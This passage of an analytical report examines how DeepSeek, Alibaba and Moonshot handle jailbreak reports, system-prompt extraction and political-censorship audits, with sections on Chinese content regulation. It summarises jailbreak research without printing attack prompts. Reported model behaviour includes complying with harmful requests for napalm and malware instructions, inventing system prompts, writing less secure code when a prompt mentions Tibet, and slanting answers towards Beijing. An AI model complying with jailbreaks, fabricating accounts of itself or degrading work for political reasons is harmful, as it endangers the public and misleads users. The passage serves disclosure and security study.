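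On 31 January, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the most widely quoted result. Their researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero to make the results easier to reproduce. They used software to detect refusals and had people check the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

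The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1. It succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*). ITPro reports success rates of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude figure may be a mistake for 36%, since SecurityWeek reports rates between 36% and 96% for every model except R1 and o1.

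Cisco wrote that R1 contrasted starkly with other leading models. That is fair for o1-preview, but Llama resisted only two of the 50 requests. A model that complies with 96% of such requests would comply with all 50, as R1 did, about one time in eight, so the test does not show that R1 was weaker than Llama. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety, but its test cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that DeepSeek put little work into safety.

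Cisco does not say whether it told DeepSeek about its findings. It also does not say whether it tested R1 on DeepSeek's service or on a downloaded copy, where DeepSeek could not have noticed the attacks. Cisco published none of the successful jailbreaks, so its post would have shown DeepSeek's engineers that R1 was weak but given them nothing specific to block. Dyos asked DeepSeek for comment and had no answer by the Sunday after publication, but that Sunday fell in the Lunar New Year holiday, so the lack of a reply is a poor test of how the company handles reports.

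### Wallarm and the system prompt

Wallarm, an API security company, says it told DeepSeek about a jailbreak that made its chatbot reveal what looked like its entire system prompt, the hidden text that a service places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. The chatbot normally refuses to reveal this text. Wallarm wrote that DeepSeek had since fixed the problem.

Wallarm published its post on 1 February 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Security*. That was 12 days after R1's release, so if Wallarm tested R1, DeepSeek received the report and fixed the problem in less than two weeks.

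The evidence that DeepSeek fixed the flaw is thin, and SecurityWeek relies on Wallarm for the claim. Wallarm does not say when or where it sent its message, when the fix was made, or how it knows the fix worked, though it presumably tried the jailbreak again. It withheld the method, citing responsible disclosure, so nobody else can repeat that check. Wallarm quotes no reply from DeepSeek, so this looks like another silent fix, although DeepSeek may have written back without Wallarm mentioning it.

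This problem was also easier to fix than most jailbreaks. A system prompt is part of the hosted service and does not come with the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek could rewrite it, or block any answer that contains long passages from it, without retraining the model. As with the open database, the report concerned the company's internal information on a system it controlled.

Wallarm may not have obtained the real system prompt. The text is several hundred words of general advice about being helpful and honest, much of it repetitive, and it does not mention DeepSeek by name. A model pressed for its hidden instructions can make up plausible ones. Wallarm could have tested for this by extracting the text in several separate conversations and comparing the wording, but it does not report doing so. It also treated the jailbroken model's references to OpenAI as a clue that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's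 models in training. This is weak evidence, because the model may only be repeating what people have written online about ChatGPT.

### DeepSeek's written answer

DeepSeek gave its only known written answer to a jailbreak report in March 2025, after CERT/CC, the American center that passes reports to vendors, sent it two jailbreaks. CERT/CC credits one to Dave Kuszmar and the other to Jacob Liddle in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on most leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems, though it rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

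CERT/CC notified DeepSeek on 6 March, and DeepSeek's statement is dated 27 March. The company thanked CERT/CC and said it had concluded, after internal discussion, that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations (text the model had made up), so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the issue "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural flaw. It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

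DeepSeek answered this report within three weeks and gave a reason, although it effectively rejected the report. It first asked whether the model had revealed real secrets, which would have been an ordinary security flaw, and decided that it had not. Tencent makes a similar distinction in its rules on Yuanbao. DeepSeek's classification also kept the matter outside the duty to report product flaws to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not the company intended this.

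DeepSeek's explanation is plausible. R1 had already given KELA a table of salaries and phone numbers for ten senior OpenAI employees, which it had almost certainly invented. But outsiders can't check the explanation, because CERT/CC did not publish the example and only DeepSeek knows its real system prompt.

DeepSeek's answer also missed the main point of the published warning. CERT/CC was concerned that attackers could get instructions about drugs, weapons, phishing and malicious software, and did not mention any leak of parameters or prompts. In response to that concern, DeepSeek only promised improvements, without giving a date or a specific measure.

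#### Affected and "not affected"

CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but the vendor entries on the same page list it as "Not Affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak and "Unknown" for Liddle's. CERT/CC's data file for security software lists DeepSeek's products as "known not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak and gives no status for Liddle's.

DeepSeek did not claim that Kuszmar's jailbreak had failed on its model, though a company that relied on the data file's "Not Affected" status could conclude that it had. DeepSeek called the report a jailbreak attack, which implies that the jailbreak had worked. "Not Affected" most likely reflects DeepSeek's opinion that there was no vulnerability. CERT/CC warns that the file supports only two statuses, affected and not affected. Neither fits a company that accepts that an attack works but denies that it exposes a flaw.

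#### What the other companies answered

| Vendor | Notified by CERT/CC (2025) | Days until publication on 25 April | Statement published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

CERT/CC published a statement from only one of the seven vendors, DeepSeek, and that statement mentions no change to the service. CERT/CC writes that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreak, but it does not name them. Some vendors without a published statement may therefore have fixed the problem, and DeepSeek may not have.

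OpenAI had handled an earlier jailbreak from Kuszmar differently. CERT/CC notified the company on 16 December 2024, and Christopher Cullen, who wrote both notes for CERT/CC, reports that OpenAI mitigated the weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Kuszmar and said the company was working to make its models more robust while keeping them useful. CERT/CC still lists OpenAI's status in that case as "Unknown", which is another reason not to rely much on these labels.

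Western companies still respond unevenly to such reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes reporting a new kind of jailbreak to three of them. OpenAI replied within days of receiving a form on 20 May 2026 and passed the findings to the responsible teams. Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback on two messages to its user-safety address, although one of its researchers answered a separate email and promised to circulate the report. Google did not reply to two reports sent through Gemini's reporting function, which it may not check for research findings.

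DeepSeek's three weeks compare favorably with this, but that is a single case, and a message from an American coordination center may get more attention than one from an individual. CERT/CC also had a working contact at DeepSeek only about five weeks after Wiz had to guess at addresses.

### An old jailbreak on a new model

More than a year after DeepSeek promised improvement, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused direct requests, but each of the three jailbreak attacks tested succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area.

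| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Attack using the user's message and the system message | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Attack that also used an optional API feature | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model was also nearly as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and coding. This matters because some jailbreaks muddle a model's answers, making them less dangerous than the success rate suggests.

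The results do not show whether DeepSeek's models had become more resistant since Cisco's test of R1, 15 months earlier. The two groups used different requests and attacks, and both got results close to 100%. V4-Pro's perfect record on direct requests may be progress, but there is no matching figure for R1 because Cisco measured only whether its program could find a jailbreak.

The old V3.2 jailbreak is the strongest evidence against DeepSeek. Struppek and colleagues call it a known vulnerability that remained completely unpatched, though there is no sign that anyone reported it to DeepSeek. A company that tests its models against jailbreaks circulating online would probably have found it, and trying it on V4-Pro would have taken a few minutes. DeepSeek therefore either missed the jailbreak or knew about it and left it in place.

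FAR.AI sometimes reports findings about model behaviour to developers. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups. Later models did this much less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The companies may have been planning those changes anyway, but the example makes it harder to assume that reporting to DeepSeek would have been pointless.

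DeepSeek has since moved its API customers from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested the October update of that model and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, including in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But Fangcun studied how the model behaves as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and did not try to jailbreak it. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of FAR.AI's three attacks on V4.1-Flash, so it is unclear whether the old jailbreak still works on DeepSeek's service. Anybody with an API account could test this, subject to DeepSeek's terms.

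### Jailbreaks of Qwen

Alibaba has left even less of a public record. It announced Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, on 27 January 2025. Three days later, KELA reported in *Alibaba’s Qwen 2.5-VL Model is Also Vulnerable to Prompt Attacks* (2025) that it had jailbroken the model. One of the methods was already well known from its use on ChatGPT in 2023. The model gave instructions for making napalm and writing malware, and it complied with a harmful request that KELA had put inside an image.

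A filter that reads only typed text would miss a request inside a picture, so Alibaba would have to check images too or train the model to refuse such requests in any form. As with DeepSeek, KELA does not mention contacting the company, and it used the post to advertise its own testing product. Three days would have been very little time for a reply and a fix anyway.

Alibaba also does not appear in CERT/CC's April 2025 note, the most useful comparison of vendors. Kuszmar and Liddle may not have tried their jailbreaks on Qwen, or the jailbreaks may have failed.

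*Qwen 3.5-Plus God Mode*, a later post by Labintcev, describes getting past the safety training of a model that Alibaba released in February 2026. Labintcev claims to have reported this to Alibaba Cloud Security before publication, but gives no date for the report and mentions no reply. The report number in the post seems to be Labintcev's own, so it does not show that Alibaba opened a case.

The post is weak evidence in other ways. Labintcev was promoting a security product, and counts it as a success that the model wrote a security advisory about its own guardrails. The model may have invented the advisory, as DeepSeek said its model had invented a system prompt. An engineer at Alibaba could have set the report aside for that reason, or because the company's published bounty rules do not mention AI models. The report is unconfirmed, and no reply from Alibaba is known.

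Moonshot has been more open about a similar finding. After the security company Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models in July 2026, Moonshot told the BBC it was reviewing the matter internally and talking to Mindgard, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. It also said it welcomed outside testing. Moonshot was answering a large news organisation, so it had more reason to comment than Alibaba did in Labintcev's case.

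### Why jailbreaks are hard to fix

When JFrog found the flaw in Kimi Code, Moonshot's engineers could find the code that checked addresses and correct it. Developers can't fix a jailbreak this way, because a model's refusals depend on the combined effect of a huge number of parameters, and nobody can yet interpret those parameters well enough to find the part that fails.

Rivasseau offers a partial explanation. Developers first train a model to answer requests and only later train it to refuse some of them. When given an unfamiliar and difficult task, the model may still answer but fail to refuse when it should. This hypothesis would explain why so many different tricks work. It would also mean that training a model against one trick doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

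Models can also become vulnerable to new jailbreaks as they improve. Rivasseau's attack produced only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which could not follow its instructions, but it worked on some newer, more capable models. A developer that had blocked every known jailbreak of its old model would still have to test the next one.

A developer can retrain a model to refuse more, but the training costs money and may make the model refuse harmless requests as well, since a chemistry student and a poisoner can ask very similar questions. OpenAI's statement to CERT/CC mentions this balance between resisting jailbreaks and staying useful. DeepSeek competes on price and performance, so it has an obvious reason to lean towards usefulness.

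Filters are quicker to change. Alibaba already has one, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard, which Labintcev mentions. But Rivasseau explains that these filters usually let through anything they do not recognise. Rivasseau's attack had too many possible versions for any developer to train a filter on all of them. A filter that blocked everything unfamiliar would catch more attacks but would also block many ordinary users.

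It is also hard to say when a jailbreak has been fixed. If a jailbreak used to work 100% of the time and now works 5% of the time, a determined attacker will still succeed after a few dozen attempts. KELA said that OpenAI had blocked an old jailbreak in its original form, but a reworded version might still work. A cautious company may prefer to promise general improvement, as DeepSeek did, because it could not honestly tell the finder that the problem was gone.

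Companies also have weaker incentives to act. Rivasseau notes that jailbreaks rarely earn bounties or CVE numbers, so there is seldom a public entry that stays open until the company responds. Companies do sometimes fix AI flaws that their policies don't cover. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding tool maker whose policy does not mention AI flaws, which patched one that let attackers run commands through prompt injection. Unlike most jailbreaks, however, that flaw had a result that any security engineer would recognise as a security problem.

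Open weights make all of these problems worse. The developer cannot repair copies on other people's machines. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer also cannot see who is using those copies or for what, as it could with a hosted model. People with the weights can alter a model so that it seldom refuses anything, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary.

This gives DeepSeek an argument for doing little, because a serious attacker could avoid a strong filter on its API by downloading the weights or using another company's copy. The argument has some force, but V4-Pro is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and many people who want to misuse a model will take the easiest route, which may well be DeepSeek's own service. A filter there would also let the company notice and block accounts that keep asking about weapons.

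Evidence from American companies indicates that developers can make hosted models much harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and Grok 4.5 in every area for $58. The comparison did not include DeepSeek, but FAR.AI's three attacks on its V4-Pro model would probably all count as universal, and the most successful one was available for free on social media.

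The two strongest models had several layers of defense, built over more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found in the other two is of a known type with an existing defense, and concludes that poor security is a choice. That is a fair criticism of DeepSeek's hosted service, but it is too simple for models released as open weights, because the developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. Jailbreaks in general are hard to cure, which explains why DeepSeek could not promise CERT/CC a complete fix, but not why a jailbreak already posted online still worked every time on a new model.

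## Audits of political bias and censorship

Complaints about political censorship are usually that a model refuses to answer or repeats a government's position as fact. Unlike the behavior described in most jailbreak reports, this may be what the developer trained the model to do.

Most of the best-known audits concern DeepSeek, and few mention sending the company their findings. Those who did contact DeepSeek asked for comment before publishing, rather than reporting a fault and asking for a fix.

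### False claims and official positions

In January 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, gave DeepSeek's chatbot the test it already used on ten Western chatbots. The test included 30 prompts based on ten false claims then spreading online, according to ThePrint. DeepSeek debunked the claims only 17% of the time, according to *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025). It tied for tenth place among the 11 chatbots.

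Censorship explains only part of this score. Fortune points out that the chatbot gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, but some of the false claims were about events of December 2024, which a model with that cutoff could hardly correct. On three of the ten claims, including one about the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines plane, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position without being asked about China, which is a clearer sign of political slant.

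A day later NewsGuard published a second test, *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* (Wang, Sadeghi and Lin, 2025), which used Chinese, Russian and Iranian false claims. DeepSeek advanced Beijing's position 60% of the time. NewsGuard chose those claims because they were state propaganda, so ordinary users would probably see that position much less often.

NewsGuard emailed DeepSeek twice on 28 January, the eve of Lunar New Year, to ask for comment. It got no response and published its audit the next day.

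The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models later that year. Its censorship test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek-V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

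CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. NIST does not mention sending either company its results.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports how nine models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from topics that the government had censored or human rights groups had reported on. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. The highest rate was 60%, for BaiChuan, and the lowest among the Chinese models was 10%, for ChatGLM,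 an early model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). No American model refused more than 3%.

Pan and Xu also found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed every key fact, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu also compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions, to check whether Chinese models do badly on sensitive ones because their training data is different or their developers have less money. The gap was much smaller on the less sensitive questions, which makes censorship the most likely main cause, although they caution that their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM refused least, which could be because it came out before China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, but could equally be because it came from a university research group.

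### Worse code after a sensitive word

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 programming tasks with no political content to test R1. Its researchers added an irrelevant phrase to the system prompt, for example that the code was for a company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 121 variations of the phrase and five attempts at each prompt, or 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model rated the security of the code. A person also rated 85 of the answers to check the AI judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

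R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, it planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then declined to help.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, because the company gives the Tibet figure for only one scenario. Earlier figures from the same research support this. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure is comparable, mentioning Tibet added only about four percentage points, and the rest of the increase came from the kind of system. Each variation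 also had only 250 answers, and with 120 variations compared with the baseline, a few large gaps will appear by luck. CrowdStrike says the effects of mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong were statistically significant, but not whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

The effect CrowdStrike reported is probably real but may be smaller than the headline suggests. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this affected its code. The Washington Post, which first reported the research in September 2025, raised other possibilities, including sabotage and a shortage of training examples from places like Tibet. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, was much less cautious, saying that Chinese models "act on" the party line.

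CrowdStrike does not say that it reported the problem to DeepSeek. The Washington Post asked DeepSeek for comment and had received no response when Tom's Hardware covered the story.

### Telling a filter from a trained answer

Political censorship, like protection against jailbreaks, can come from a filter on the developer's servers or from the model's training. Researchers can tell which by putting the same questions to the hosted model and to a downloaded copy. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) did this with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model with open weights. Of 10,030 questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three Western models treated as harmless, a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The model was much stricter on Alibaba's official chat website.

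If the website used the same weights, Alibaba must have added most of the censorship outside the model. Naseh and colleagues give no count for the website and could not see how the extra layer worked.

The downloaded copy of R1, by contrast, censored all 10,030 questions, but the researchers had selected those questions because R1 censored them. In a fairer test, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. It usually skipped its normal reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Since no DeepSeek server was involved, this behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals CrowdStrike found must too, because it also tested the open model directly.

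R1 readily summarised and translated sensitive articles, though. DeepSeek may have focused its censorship training on direct questions, without trying to keep the information from users altogether.

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to R1, once through DeepSeek's own service and once through Amazon's cloud. DeepSeek's version differed markedly from the other models they tested, but Amazon's did not. This result is probably compatible with that of Naseh and colleagues, who looked for questions that R1 would censor, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method detects only a large average difference across all the questions. DeepSeek's service probably adds further censorship to a model that already has some. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion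 about R1.

Researchers cannot make this comparison for a model whose weights are secret, but they can still find clues. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on questions about Taiwan, and some sensitive prompts produced a server error. A model only writes text, so the error almost certainly came from the software around the model.

Outsiders can try to remove trained censorship from a downloaded model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Its version censored none of its answers to 10,030 questions, but it made new errors, such as calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests.

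Other attempts to remove the official slant from Chinese models have had mixed results. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company. CTGT used 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and one that did not mention it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused the questions about China or softened its answers in China's favour, but a new model that CTGT trained on its output did not. By contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. CTGT tested only one pair of models, so its success may not be typical.

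### Who asked the developers, and what changed

| Audit | Who contacted the developer | Known answer | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, DeepSeek chatbot, January 2025 | NewsGuard, by two emails asking for comment | None by the next day | Unknown; NewsGuard planned to leave models unnamed in future |
| Naseh and colleagues, R1, May 2025 | No contact mentioned | None known | V4-Flash still censored in July 2026 |
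| NIST, three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | No contact mentioned | None known | V4-Flash still censored in July 2026 |
| CrowdStrike, R1, November 2025 | The Washington Post, asking for comment | None when Tom's Hardware reported | No known repeat |
| NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No contact mentioned | None known | No known repeat |
| CTGT, V4-Flash, July 2026 | Semafor, asking for comment | None | No known repeat on V4.1-Flash |

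Most of DeepSeek's non-responses in this table were to the press. None of these auditors says that it sent its results to the company's security mailbox or engineers, so the record does not show that DeepSeek ever received a bias report and rejected it.

DeepSeek's later models were still censored. China Media Project (2025), using data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, found that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to then. CAISI also found R1-0528 more censored than any other Chinese model it had tested. In July 2026 *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often models complied with requests based on political claims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those based on true claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Between the same two groups of requests,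 V4-Pro's compliance rate fell by 55 percentage points, while the rates of ten of the 19 models tested fell by less than ten.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that refusals on sensitive subjects in Alibaba's Qwen models fell to zero by Qwen3.5, while steering towards the official view rose to the top of the scale used to measure it. A human review of answers to 32 Chinese-language questions found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) traces the same shift through four generations of Qwen models that read images. An auditor who counted only refusals could mistake this shift for greater openness.

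Nothing connects these changes to outside reports. One possible cause is pressure from regulators. Pan and Xu cite an account by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which Chinese officials check whether models give enough "appropriate responses" to sensitive questions. A model that gives the approved answer to every question would do better on such a check than one that refuses.

### When the developer may see no fault

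The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If an auditor reports that DeepSeek's chatbot won't discuss Tiananmen Square, the company may therefore see the report as a request to break the law. Even an engineer who agreed with the auditor couldn't simply fix the problem.

Companies may also censor more than the law requires, because censoring too little is riskier for them than censoring too much. Outsiders can rarely tell which refusals the law requires and which the company added as a precaution, and the company has little reason to explain.

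In other cases the two sides disagree about the facts. CAISI counts certain statements as misleading party narratives, but a Chinese developer may regard some of them, especially those on Taiwan, as the correct official position. Arbabi and Kerschbaum avoid this argument by measuring only how far a model's answers differ from those of other companies' models. They can identify an outlier this way without deciding who is right, but a developer can reasonably reply that differing from other models is not a fault.

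None of this applies to the code CrowdStrike tested. No known Chinese rule requires insecure software, and many of the industrial systems in Tibet presumably belong to the Chinese state or Chinese companies. DeepSeek could train a model on the same programming tasks with and without place names and penalise it whenever the quality differed. This would require no political judgement and carry no obvious legal risk. If CrowdStrike's explanation is correct, though, the problem is a side effect of political training, so DeepSeek might have to repeat the correction with each new model.

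It is harder to judge whether refusing to write code for Falun Gong is a fault, because China bans the movement. R1 also refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware, and hardly any developer would call that a fault.

Some of the other findings also go beyond what the rules seem to require. DeepSeek might have to avoid praising Liu Xiaobo, but no rule requires a chatbot to misidentify him as a Japanese scientist, or to bring up Beijing's position when a user asks about a plane crash in another country. These would be good findings to report privately to a Chinese developer, because the developer would have a much harder time blaming the law for a refusal to fix them. No auditor is known to have tried this.

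### The auditors' interests and Western models

Several auditors benefit when Chinese models do badly. CrowdStrike sells security products, and NewsGuard sells information about unreliable sources. CAISI is part of a government that treats China as a rival in AI. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* traces the project to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for testing how closely Chinese models follow the state's narratives. CAISI described the results as preliminary, according to MeriTalk.

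These interests could affect which questions an auditor asks and which results it publishes. But they are a poor reason to dismiss the main finding, because a Swedish government agency and academics in the United States and Canada have also found political slant in Chinese models.

Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so a refusal by R1 would have been weak evidence of censorship. The researchers therefore kept only the questions that Western models classified as safe.

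Western models have political slants too, although no law like China's requires them. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of center. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favorable the descriptions were. Chinese and Western models differed, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Uren gives the example of Grok, which insisted that its owner, Elon Musk, was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

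Western models also show some slant towards Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models to follow Chinese content rules, so the likely cause is the Chinese text in their training data, much of which reflects state media and censorship. The same cause may explain part of the difference between Kimi's answers in Chinese and English, and Moonshot could not remove that part just by switching off a filter.

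Western developers have not steadily reduced their models' slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how equally they treat requests from opposing political sides. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%. xAI's scores fell from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48.4% for Grok 4.3.

These scores measure the models and do not show whether the companies responded to complaints. NewsGuard's audit does not allow a comparison with Western developers, because it named DeepSeek but kept the ten Western chatbots anonymous, so their makers had no public result to respond to. The closest documented comparison is FAR.AI's report on harmful persuasion, which did not test political bias. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic improved after that report.

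## Chinese content rules and complaint duties

Chinese companies must by law answer some complaints about what their chatbots write. This duty comes from the Interim Measures, the rules for public AI services that the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies put into force on 15 August 2023. The Vulnerability Regulations contain no similar duty.

### What the Interim Measures require

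The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, by app, website or API. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures are harder to apply to open-weight models, because the rules define a provider as whoever uses the technology to run a service. If a Chinese travel company downloads Qwen and builds a public chatbot on it, the travel company is a provider, but Qwen's developer, Alibaba, may not be one for that chatbot.

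Article 4 requires services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bars them from producing content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subversion or separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information, or anything "harming the nation's image". It also requires measures to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region and other traits, and to make answers more accurate. Under Article 9 the provider is responsible for the output as its producer, so a company can't easily blame the model or the user.

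Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by means "such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. If people use the service for illegal activities, the company must warn or suspend them, keep the records and report them. It is unclear whether testing a chatbot by coaxing it into forbidden answers would count as illegal activity, but a tester in China has reason to be careful.

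Article 15 of the Interim Measures, the most useful provision for outsiders, requires providers to set up "easy complaint and reporting portals", publish how they handle complaints and how long a response will take, and tell people the outcome. The Measures set no deadline, so each company chooses its own. They also don't limit what complaints can be about, so a report of a jailbreak or a false statement would seem to qualify as well as one about politics. If the company does nothing, Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities, who can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

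Someone who reports a problem and wants a reply may therefore do better with a chatbot's complaint form than with its security mailbox. Johann Rehberger got an answer from DeepSeek through its complaint form, though that is only one case.

### Registration and the national standard

Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In practice, developers register a model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it as a public chatbot.

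The main guide to what a model should be able to pass is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, translated into English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to registration, so a developer that ignored it would be taking a risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. CSET, which translated it, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

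The standard lists 31 types of risk in five categories:

| Category | Types of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy |
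| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

Developers keep three banks of test questions, update them at least monthly, and test the model on random samples from each:

| What the test measures | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
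| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
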